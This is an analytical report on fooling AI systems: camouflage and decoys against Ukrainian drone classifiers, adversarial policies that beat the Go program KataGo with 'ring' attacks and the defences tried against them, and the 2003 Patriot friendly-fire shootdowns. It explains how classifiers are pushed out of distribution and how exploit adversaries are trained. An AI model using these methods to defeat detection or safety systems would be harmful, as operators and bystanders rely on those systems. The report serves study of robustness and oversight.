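Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, counted at least two patterns in the first photographs of the trucks, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. Both covered most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres. They resemble the dazzle paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for warships in 1917, which made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's course and speed. On a truck, the paint may instead prevent a drone's detector from recognising the vehicle as a truck.

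Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with each label. Russian trucks in its training pictures are mostly dark green, and many carry the letter Z, the symbol of the invasion, so the detector may have learned to rely on both. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that dazzle paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution" for the classifier, meaning that they no longer resemble its training examples. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his Radionavigation Laboratory, calls this weakness brittleness.

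Paint can hide a truck from a detector without making it look like something else. The detector gives each candidate object a score and reports only objects that score above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.6 and stripes lower a green truck's score from 0.9 to 0.5, no square appears on the operator's screen, although the software still rates the object as fairly truck-like.

An out-of-distribution detector might limit the damage by flagging unfamiliar objects driving along a military supply road for the operator to check. There is no public information on whether the Hornet has such a detector.

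Neither army has published a measurement of how well the paint works, and no independent test appears to be public. One of the Russian bloggers quoted in France 24's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern algorithms. A Hornet operator with the call sign Malina told Okunev that his crew welcomed the painting and that the Russians "should definitely keep doing it", though a crew hindered by the stripes would also have good reason to say this.

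Published strike videos can't settle the question either. NDTV reports about 150 strikes on Russian supply vehicles that analysts had located since early May. Trucks that the software missed leave no strike video, so even an exact count of striped wrecks would not give the detection rate.

A controlled trial would be fairly easy. Testers could drive a green truck and a striped one of the same model along the same road, fly the same camera over both at different heights and times of day, and compare how often the software flagged each. Ukraine could do this with captured trucks and may already have, but it would gain little by publishing the result.

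### Human operators, thermal cameras and conspicuous paint

The most common objection to the stripes is that a person still chooses the target. Lrytas quotes Defense Express, a Ukrainian military publication, which argues that once an operator has a zebra-striped truck in their sights, the paint will have at most a minor psychological effect. Humphreys agrees that a person can easily see through the disguise.

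But the operator may never look closely at a truck that the software has not flagged. Newdick presumes the stripes are meant to work during the search, while a Russian blogger quoted by France 24 thought they were meant to work during the Hornet's final approach. Newdick's explanation is more plausible, because bold stripes would probably make a truck easier to track once someone had marked it as a target.

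How much the paint helps then depends on how closely the operator watches the video. In an invented example, the software flags 80% of green trucks but only 50% of striped ones. An operator who watches a single drone's video notices 60% of green trucks unaided and 70% of striped ones, because they stand out. If the two miss trucks independently, the chance that at least one of them finds a truck is

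green: 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92%
striped: 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 85%

The software has become much worse, but the crew as a whole has lost only 7 points. Now suppose that the operator supervises several drones, which the Hornet's "choose-and-forget" attack makes possible, and notices only 15% of green trucks and 20% of striped ones unaided:

green: 1 − 0.2 × 0.85 = 83%
striped: 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%

The same paint now lowers the crew's score by 23 points. If these numbers are roughly right, the stripes will become more useful to Russia as Ukraine gives each operator more drones to watch.

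A stronger objection in principle is that thermal cameras detect heat from engines and bodies. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that dazzle paint would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on such cameras. The objection may hold for many Ukrainian drones but not for the Hornet, which the paint was apparently meant to defeat and which seems to rely on daylight. Shumlianskyi describes two daytime cameras on the Hornet, one facing forward and one down, and says that Russian reports of an experimental thermal camera began only in early spring 2026.

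Stripes are also far easier for people to see than dark green. Newdick concludes that they are worth using only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, either directly or through a camera. He adds that developers could train a drone to search for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. The stripes would then identify the truck as Russian more reliably than the green paint did.

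That remedy is risky because, as Marijan warned, a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Military and civilian vehicles share many of these roads, so such an error could lead a crew to attack a civilian lorry, which no lawful commander would intend. Developers usually want a detector to generalise, but De Cubber similarly cautioned that one trained on military buses should not apply what it has learned to school buses.

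### Tyres on aircraft wings

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite images showed bombers at their bases with old tyres laid across the wings and fuselage. TWZ, a defence news site, suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera view with a stored image of the target. The tyres break up the clean outline and large smooth surfaces that an aircraft shows from above.

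In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as a "classic unclassified example" in a discussion of AI models and data. She said that if you are looking for a plane and somebody puts tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

Moore's remark supports the idea that tyres can confuse image recognition, and she was well placed to know. Newdick treats it as confirmation of TWZ's theory, but Moore gave no error rate, did not say which models had failed, and did not claim that tyres had caused a Ukrainian weapon to miss an aircraft. Her example is therefore little evidence of how often the method has worked.

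Disguise is also in some ways less useful for a parked bomber than for a moving truck. The bomber stays in one place for hours or days, so an attacker with a recent satellite image can aim at its coordinates, and a weapon that reaches them accurately does not need to recognise the aircraft. An attacker cannot target a moving truck this way.

### Collecting, labelling, retraining

Ukraine can respond to new paint by retraining its detectors, much as the US Air Force rewrites its radar libraries. Crews first have to collect footage of the new pattern. Humphreys estimates that retraining would take thousands of images. A camera that records 30 frames a second would collect 3,000 in ten passes of ten seconds each, but most of those frames would be nearly identical. A detector trained on ten striped trucks filmed at noon may therefore still miss another striped truck at dusk.

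If a unit saves only the clips in which the software flagged something, it will lose the footage it needs most, of trucks that the software missed. Somebody has to review the unflagged video or record each case in which an operator spotted a truck before the software did.

Next, people have to label the images, usually by drawing a box around each vehicle. An existing detector can speed this up by proposing boxes for a person to check, but it helps least with the trucks it doesn't recognise. The developers then retrain the model on both old and new images. They also need to test that it still finds green trucks and has not started to flag civilian vehicles. Finally, the new version has to reach the drones, including those already packed in crates near the front.

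Neither Ukraine nor the Hornet's manufacturer has published how long all this takes. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL only that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting. A Ukrainian commander with the call sign Chicago told Okunev that his unit updates its software as the enemy improves its defences, but did not say how often. The Azov officer told TWZ that "in three months everything can change", and that a GPS signal or radio frequency that works today may be useless in a month. He was describing navigation and control systems, so his figures are at most a rough guide to the overall pace of the war.

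Painting may be faster than retraining. The zebra and leaf patterns appeared within days of each other, though two workshops may have come up with them independently. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because Russia can change the pattern once Ukraine has retrained, and Ukraine would then have to retrain again.

Developers could try to prepare a detector for new paint patterns through domain randomisation, which here means training it on computer models of trucks in thousands of random patterns. The detector would then have to rely on features that paint disguises less easily, such as the shape of the cab and the position of the wheels. Newdick notes that algorithms can train quickly in a digital environment, but says it is unclear how hard it would be to cope with an endless supply of patterns. He also reports Moore's concern that programmers could spend inordinate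 amounts of time on computer vision for very little gain.

If Russian crews change only the paint, the developers probably have the advantage, because they can copy a new model onto every drone while the crews have to repaint trucks one at a time. The crews could regain the advantage with nets, branches or false cargo covers, which change a truck's shape as well as its colour.

### Physical and electronic decoys

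Camouflage makes software miss real targets, and decoys make it report false ones. A striped truck might trigger an out-of-distribution detector, but a good decoy looks too familiar to do so.

The cheapest decoys are painted on the ground. Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete, according to RFE/RL. The best-documented decoys are unarmed drones, which Russia has sent along with its Shahed and Geran attack drones since 2024. Some are Gerberas, made of foam, and others are Parodiyas, made of wood. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves strongly back to their source, so that a small, cheap drone looks like an armed one on radar.

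War on the Rocks, a US journal of military affairs, cites media reports that foam and wood decoys made up half of the swarms launched at Ukraine. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. A defender who fires at everything therefore spends half of his missiles on decoys. Ukraine has reduced this loss with interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs about $2,500. It also makes its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian defences.

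The cost of a decoy is harder to recoup on the ground. An inflatable armoured vehicle costs between $10,000 and $100,000, less than half the $216,717 the Pentagon paid for a Javelin anti-tank missile in 2021. But the commander of Ukraine's drone forces puts the cost of a mass-produced attack drone at $400, excluding the explosive and any special sensor. At that price, a $10,000 inflatable would have to absorb 25 drones to cost the attacker as much as it cost its owner. It can still be worth the money if it saves a vehicle or hides where an attack will come from.

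Electronic decoys imitate the transmissions of a headquarters or a vehicle. A cheap radio emitter might make an inflatable tank more convincing by transmitting signals like those of an occupied tank. The article in War on the Rocks proposes disposable emitters that would cost a fraction of the price of a $400 drone, but acknowledges that there is no documented use of them at that price.

The article's author founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The author discloses this and acknowledges the limits of the evidence, calling the effect of decoys on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". The author did observe a deception aimed at people, from a command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025. The author made a radio call pretending to speak from a trench that might already have fallen. Two minutes later, a drone's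 thermal camera showed two soldiers, apparently with a prisoner, coming out of a bunker there to search the trench. The Russians had intercepted the call, and their reaction revealed that they held the trench.

A new decoy might fool a classifier in a similar way at first. Once developers have confirmed examples to train it on, the classifier could learn to label the decoy as a fake. The article suggests that this delay is probably short, but nobody outside the armies can measure it because the armies do not publish their classifiers' outputs.

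The 1999 Kosovo war is a useful precedent because people chose the targets. Yugoslav forces put out dummy tanks and bridges, and dummy guns made from logs and old truck wheels. NATO pilots, who often stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, attacked some of the dummies. After the war NATO credited its aircraft with hits on 93 tanks, although its investigators found far fewer wrecks. Decoys may not explain the whole gap, since Yugoslav forces could have removed damaged tanks. But the episode is a reason to doubt that having a person choose the targets is enough to defeat decoys if that person sees little more than the software does.

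### An invented example: 98% or 47% real targets

Decoys can spoil a campaign even if the classifier recognises real vehicles as well as ever. Suppose that there are R real vehicles and D decoys in an area. The system finds a share h of the real vehicles and accepts a share a of the decoys as real. If the crew attacks everything that the system reports, the share of attacks on real vehicles follows from the same reasoning as the share of real radar alarms:

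Rh / (Rh + Da)

Take 100 real vehicles, of which the system finds 90%. The following numbers are invented.

| | 10% of decoys accepted | 50% of decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 decoys | 90 of 92 attacks (98%) | 90 of 100 attacks (90%) |
| 200 decoys | 90 of 110 attacks (82%) | 90 of 190 attacks (47%) |

The system finds 90 real vehicles in every case, so it would score 90% on a test without decoys whether it later wasted 2 drones on decoys or 100. In this example, using more decoys or better ones would not by itself reduce the share of its targets that are real below 80%, but doing both reduces it to less than half.

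An attacker with plenty of drones still destroys the 90 vehicles but uses more drones to do it. If he has only 95 drones and can't tell the 190 reported targets apart, he will hit about 45 real vehicles. If paint also lowers the share of real vehicles found from 90% to 60%, only 60 of 160 reported targets are real, or 38%.

An operator with time and a clear picture can recover much of the loss. Suppose he checks all 190 reports, rejects 80% of the decoys and wrongly rejects 5% of the real vehicles. About 86 real vehicles and 20 decoys remain, so 81% of the attacks are on real targets. His checks save 80 drones, worth $480,000 at Hornet prices, but let four or five real vehicles escape.

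Crews can also check whether the targets they hit were real. The Azov officer mentioned attacks in which one drone watches the target while another strikes it. The watching drone's video can show the difference, because a real fuel tanker burns and an inflatable one collapses. If the share of collapsed targets rises from one week to the next, the crew learns that the decoys are getting better or more numerous, even if the classifier's confidence has not changed.

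## When an opponent trains against a fixed policy: experiments with Go programs

Neither side in Ukraine publishes how often paint or decoys defeat the other's software, so combat records can't show how much worse a capable system performs once an opponent has studied it. Researchers have measured this in the board game Go, where they can keep a program unchanged while they train an opponent to beat it.

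In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game favours the program under attack in several ways. The best programs play far better than any human, both players see the whole board, and an opponent can only make legal moves. The simulator is also perfect because it only has to apply the rules, so noisy sensors or wrong physics can't cause a program to fail.

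### Self-play and the positions it leaves out

KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time of the first experiments, learned by playing against copies of itself (self-play), so its opponent improved as it did. Its neural network gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, a search explores continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. Training adjusts the network to better predict the moves that the search rated highest and the actual results of the games.

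But the opponent also determines which positions the network learns from. Let d(π, α) be the distribution of positions that arise when policy π plays against policy α. KataGo trained on d(π, π), but against an enemy it faces d(π, α). A position that no competent copy of KataGo would aim for is rare in training, even if another opponent could easily create it. This resembles covariate shift, since the rules still determine the right move and only the positions are unfamiliar.

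In theory, idealised forms of self-play end in a strategy that nobody can exploit, but actual training can miss a whole type of opponent. For example, a rock-paper-scissors program that has only met rock and paper will learn to play paper. It will look unbeatable against those opponents but lose to anyone who plays scissors.

The exploitability of a policy π measures how badly it does against the best possible opponent:

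E(π) = max over α of W(α, π) − 1/2

where W(α, π) is the share of games that α wins when the players take each colour equally often. Perfect play guarantees half the games, so a perfect player has an exploitability of zero. Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, but any opponent that researchers find gives a lower limit.

### An adversary trained on a frozen KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such an opponent by freezing KataGo and training a much smaller network against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. The researchers gave themselves "gray-box" access, meaning they could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but could not read its weights, the numbers set by training. The adversary used these evaluations to predict KataGo's replies during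 its own search.

A network that starts from random weights loses every game to KataGo and learns little from the losses. The adversary therefore began training against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. In later stages, KataGo searched more deeply.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass, which ends the game if the opponent passes too. KataGo's network typically predicted a win by about 135 points one move before it lost by 86. This method stopped working once KataGo searched a few dozen positions per move.

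Wang and colleagues then added a rule that barred KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But the rule created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whichever side plays first loses its stones, and the patched program could no longer pass to avoid playing first. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs.

Repeating the training against the patched program also produced a more serious attack. The new adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. This adversary won all of its 1,048 games against the patched program without search. Against the original KataGo, it won

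- 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans,
- 82% at a million positions,
- 72% at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

KataGo's exploitability when it searches 4,096 positions per move is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. Searching deeper helps, but the search uses the same network to evaluate positions, and the network misjudges rings of stones. For most of a game it went on to lose, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the ring was captured. A monitor that checked for low confidence would not have raised an alarm in time.

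Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur can defend against these attacks virtually every time by capturing the small inner group first. To save the game, though, a human supervisor would have to look at the right part of the board and overrule a program that is almost always the better player.

### Weak players who win

The adversary is bad at Go. *Human games*, a page on the researchers' website, records that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. According to the page, the adversary was at some disadvantage because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. Even so, the result shows why a ranking by strength is a poor guide to security, because the adversary lost to a novice but beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

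People can also use the method without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the ring to beat several other leading programs.

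The adversary itself transferred less well. It won 8 of 132 games against the program Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, though any wins are remarkable for such a weak player. It was still predicting KataGo's moves in these games and could not adapt when its opponents played differently, whereas the human understood the idea and adjusted it.

### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness.

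KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun to apply the simplest defense. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions with a ring under construction, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained program became practically immune to the original adversary, but two newly trained adversaries beat the December 2023 version. The first built a different ring. The second used an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones and can't take them back because of a rule against repeating positions. Wu added both attacks to the training. Against the May 2024 version, the first adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3% and the second's from 91% to zero. The researchers then trained another adversary, which beat that version by building a larger ring.

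The second defence automated this cycle over nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained the program against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the updated program. The program played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The final program could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, still beat it with another variant of the ring.

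For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suspected that such a network evaluates the safety of a large group too locally. The researchers trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, from scratch to about the level of top professionals, but it was also vulnerable to the ring attack.

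| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computation, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 (ring) | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (gift of two stones) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
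| Nine rounds, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of its games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But the nine rounds also weakened the program's ordinary play, and the hardened program lost 66% of its games to the KataGo network it had started from.

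The vision transformer's result shows that convolutional networks are not the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, and *SUB-PLAY* (2024) calls it the fundamental reason such adversaries exist. That is plausible but unproven, because the transformer also learned by self-play. Testing this would require changing the training method while keeping everything else the same.

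A failed attack is weak evidence that a program is secure. The adversaries in the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did poorly, but the ninth adversary later beat the same versions of the program. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. An evaluator who stopped at those rounds might have wrongly declared the program secure.

### Varied opponents and repeated attacks

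As a remedy, both teams suggest training against a population of opponents. In one method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the software keeps its earlier policies in a pool, calculates a mixture of them that is hard to beat, trains a new policy against the mixture and adds that policy to the pool. The AI company DeepMind used another method, a league, to train its StarCraft II program AlphaStar. A league also includes exploiters, which are agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Exploiters can produce the odd positions that self-play lacks. Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent, with its 30 extra opponents, used a modest form of population training.

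*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how exploitable each trained policy was by freezing it and training an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. A policy trained without a learning opponent was easier to exploit than almost all the policies from two-player methods, which included a league and PSRO. The comparison supports training against opponents that learn, but it doesn't show how much a population of opponents would have helped KataGo, which trained by playing itself and so already had a learning opponent.

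Using a population of policies takes a lot of computation. Each new member needs its own training run, and playing every member against every other takes n(n − 1)/2 pairings, which is 45 for ten policies and 4,950 for a hundred. Like domain randomisation, a population covers only what the simulator allows.

The other remedy is to keep searching for exploits and train each one away. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as teaching the program to resist them. Because an enemy needs only one attack that works, the defender has to find many, so faster searches would help a great deal. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an adversary. A tester would still have to check that an enemy could create those situations.

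Outside pure contests such as Go, an adversary rewarded only for the other player's failure can learn to ruin the game for both. This happened in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), where every policy the adversary faced scored zero. When the researchers required adversaries to act in their own interest as well, the attacks exposed real weaknesses, and training against them made policies more robust. A simulated enemy pilot needs a similar restriction. Otherwise it may learn to ram every aircraft it meets, and the agent will prepare for an enemy indifferent to its own survival.

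Tseng and colleagues also propose defences that update the program while an opponent is learning to exploit it. Updating a weapon's software in this way would weaken the test evidence, as the constant software changes on the X-62A did.

These newer studies improve both attacks and defences, but no public result seems to show a Go program that can withstand a newly trained adversary.

### How much access an enemy needs

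The ring adversary played about a million games. An enemy who met a real system ten times a day would need 277 years to have as many encounters, and he could lose an aircraft each time he failed. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the Go results apply to war.

But the adversary needed those games to discover the weakness, whereas the expert who copied it needed only some records of its play. An enemy could therefore search for a weakness outside combat and use what he finds in combat. If he captures a working system, he may be able to query it much as the researchers queried KataGo. If he also extracts the weights, he can run as many copies as he likes. He still has to build a simulator to run them in, and the sim-to-real gap then affects him too, because a manoeuvre that defeats the captured policy in his simulator may fail in real flight. The Go researchers avoided this problem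 because they trained their adversary in the same game in which they tested it.

An opponent who hasn't captured a system can observe it repeatedly and train an imitation. The results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that an attack developed against an imitation will rarely work unchanged on the real system, although a human who understands the attack may be able to adapt it. They also suggest that programs trained in similar ways share weaknesses. If two rival air forces both use self-play in similar simulators, each might learn about the other's agents by attacking its own.

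Regularly changing the policy gives some protection. Wang and colleagues found that adversaries trained against one version of KataGo did worse against another, even when that version was the weaker player. But KataGo's broad weakness to rings of stones remained after years of updates. An enemy who finds such a weakness can exploit it against every aircraft that uses the policy, whereas human pilots make different mistakes from one another.

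Combat is also noisier than Go. An exploit that depends on an exact sequence of moves would probably fail if turbulence or a late radar contact disrupted that sequence. A general blind spot, such as a poor response to one kind of approach, would be more likely to remain exploitable.

Published work on air combat gives little direct evidence. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, report that the simulated opponents in today's pilot training act predictably. Some developers now vary the opponents that their agents train against. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), agents that fight beyond visual range train against a pool of opponents that starts with a rule-based expert and gains learned policies during training. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control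 of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) alternates between training a flight controller and training an adversary that tries to destabilise the aircraft in a zero-sum game. This prepares the controller for severe disturbances but not for an enemy's tactics.

These studies use adversaries to train an agent. In the Go experiments, researchers also froze the finished agent and trained a new opponent against it. No public study seems to have done this with an air combat agent, though armed forces may have done so in secret. Lockheed tested its AlphaDogfight agent against familiar kinds of opponent, which gives little indication of how it would perform against one trained specifically to beat it. The force that owns an agent is best placed to run such a test before accepting the agent, because it already has the weights, the simulator and time for a million fights.

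## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the limits of human supervision

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. An American pilot also attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet. Patriot did not use machine learning then; programmers had hand-written its rules for telling aircraft from missiles. The case is relevant here because people were supervising an automated weapon in conditions for which neither they nor the weapon was prepared, and official inquiries described what the operators saw and did.

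### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. The radar finds an object, the software classifies it, and the crew see the result as a symbol on a screen. An operator must authorise firing in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he reports that an engineer told him the automatic mode's rules came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. Moving the rules to this setting was a distribution shift, even though no model had been trained.

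Early studies found the rules too brittle for use against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army still came to trust the automatic mode, and in 1992 Hawley failed to persuade its system and training developers to be more cautious.

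### The Tornado, 23 March

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry. At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them.

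The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The rules of engagement let them shoot in self-defence without asking a higher headquarters. US Central Command's investigation found that they had followed those rules, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

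The board found several causes. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fit it. The board thought the definition should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, though these codes would not have helped if the entire transponder had lost power.

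The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they did not have the wider picture of the airspace. Everything they could see pointed to a missile, but the evidence was weaker than it seemed because the software had already used the missing IFF reply to classify the track. A crew who treated the missing reply as confirmation of that classification were counting the same fact twice.

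The shot that destroyed the British aircraft was within the rules, but it was not what the commander intended. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war.

### The F-16, 24 March

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* said the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but may have thought it was Iraqi.

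In this case the pilot controlled the weapon and made the decision himself. If a missile was coming, he had only until it arrived to decide. The soldiers on the ground also misunderstood what was happening. The AI Incident Database quotes a television reporter with the battery, who said that everyone there thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire.

Other pilots had survived similar encounters. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the military historian Benjamin Lambeth on crews who dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called radar control aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock. These calls could work only if the controllers reached the right battery in time.

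### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check the target again before a missile was fired. The software remained in automatic mode.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala on their way back to their carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account that one Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. The agreement made the operators at all three sites more confident that they were tracking a missile. The second battery launched two interceptors and shot down the jet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant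 Nathan White.

Accounts differ on whether anyone ordered the launch. The Post reports that the command centre ordered two missiles launched. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation as saying that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He either did not know that the battery was in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The words NBC quotes fit Hawley's version, in which nobody decided to shoot, better than the Post's.

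Central Command's summary did not explain the misidentification. Hawley attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference. He writes that there was no missile, and that when the interceptor switched on its seeker to look for one, it found the F/A-18. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, adds that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could generate false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks".

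The second battery's report may therefore have confirmed nothing. Suppose the odds of a real missile are 1 to 10 before any report, and a report is 20 times as likely if there is a missile as if there is not. One report raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. A second, independent report raises them to 40 to 1, or 98%. But if interference that causes a false report at one battery always causes one at the other, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 67%. The operators' growing confidence would have been reasonable only if the batteries' errors had been independent.

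### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed the shootdowns on a mismatch between Patriot's operating procedure and the war. The procedure was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks, but over 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile.

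With about 60 batteries in the region, the board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. If Patriots made five million observations and the software mistook one in a million for a missile, it would report five false missiles alongside the nine real ones. At one error in 100,000, it would report 50 false missiles, and only 15% of its missile warnings would be real. A test with a few hundred friendly aircraft would probably not reveal either error rate.

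The ghost tracks were far more common than the shootdowns. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) cites a report by the Dallas station KTVT that they appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion. Soldiers trying to check them with other batteries had only malfunctioning mobile phones. If that number is right, most ghost tracks did not lead to a launch, so crews did not simply shoot at whatever the screen showed. But even if crews caught 99% of several hundred false tracks, they would still miss a few.

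In the report's terms, the Tornado was a case of covariate shift. It was a friendly aircraft, but its silent transponder made it look different from the friendly aircraft the system expected. A ghost track is closer to semantic shift, because the system reported a missile where there was no object. Both conditions arose without any action by an opponent.

Much of this was known beforehand. IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but Ding notes that the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal paper, says that during the war Patriot sites in different countries did not tell one another about the anomalies they saw.

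### Automation bias and lost skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's answer without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the system has not flagged it. Hawley calls the result automation misuse, and writes that the Army's investigation identified it as a major contributor to the shootdowns. The Army had encouraged crews to trust the system. The British board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust it, and that their training did not focus on recognising false alarms.

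Trust also grows with experience, because operators have little reason to keep checking a system that has been right for weeks. Hawley's investigation began with an email in which an Army general described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long periods. When something does happen, an operator who has been watching passively must first spend some of the little time available working out what is going on.

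Operators also lose skill when software classifies tracks for them, because they get less practice recognizing an ordinary descent on the screen than they would classifying by hand. They still need that skill for the difficult cases, which are the ones the software gets wrong. Hawley therefore rejects the common belief that automation reduces the need for training. The Army had reduced both training and crew experience after the 1991 war.

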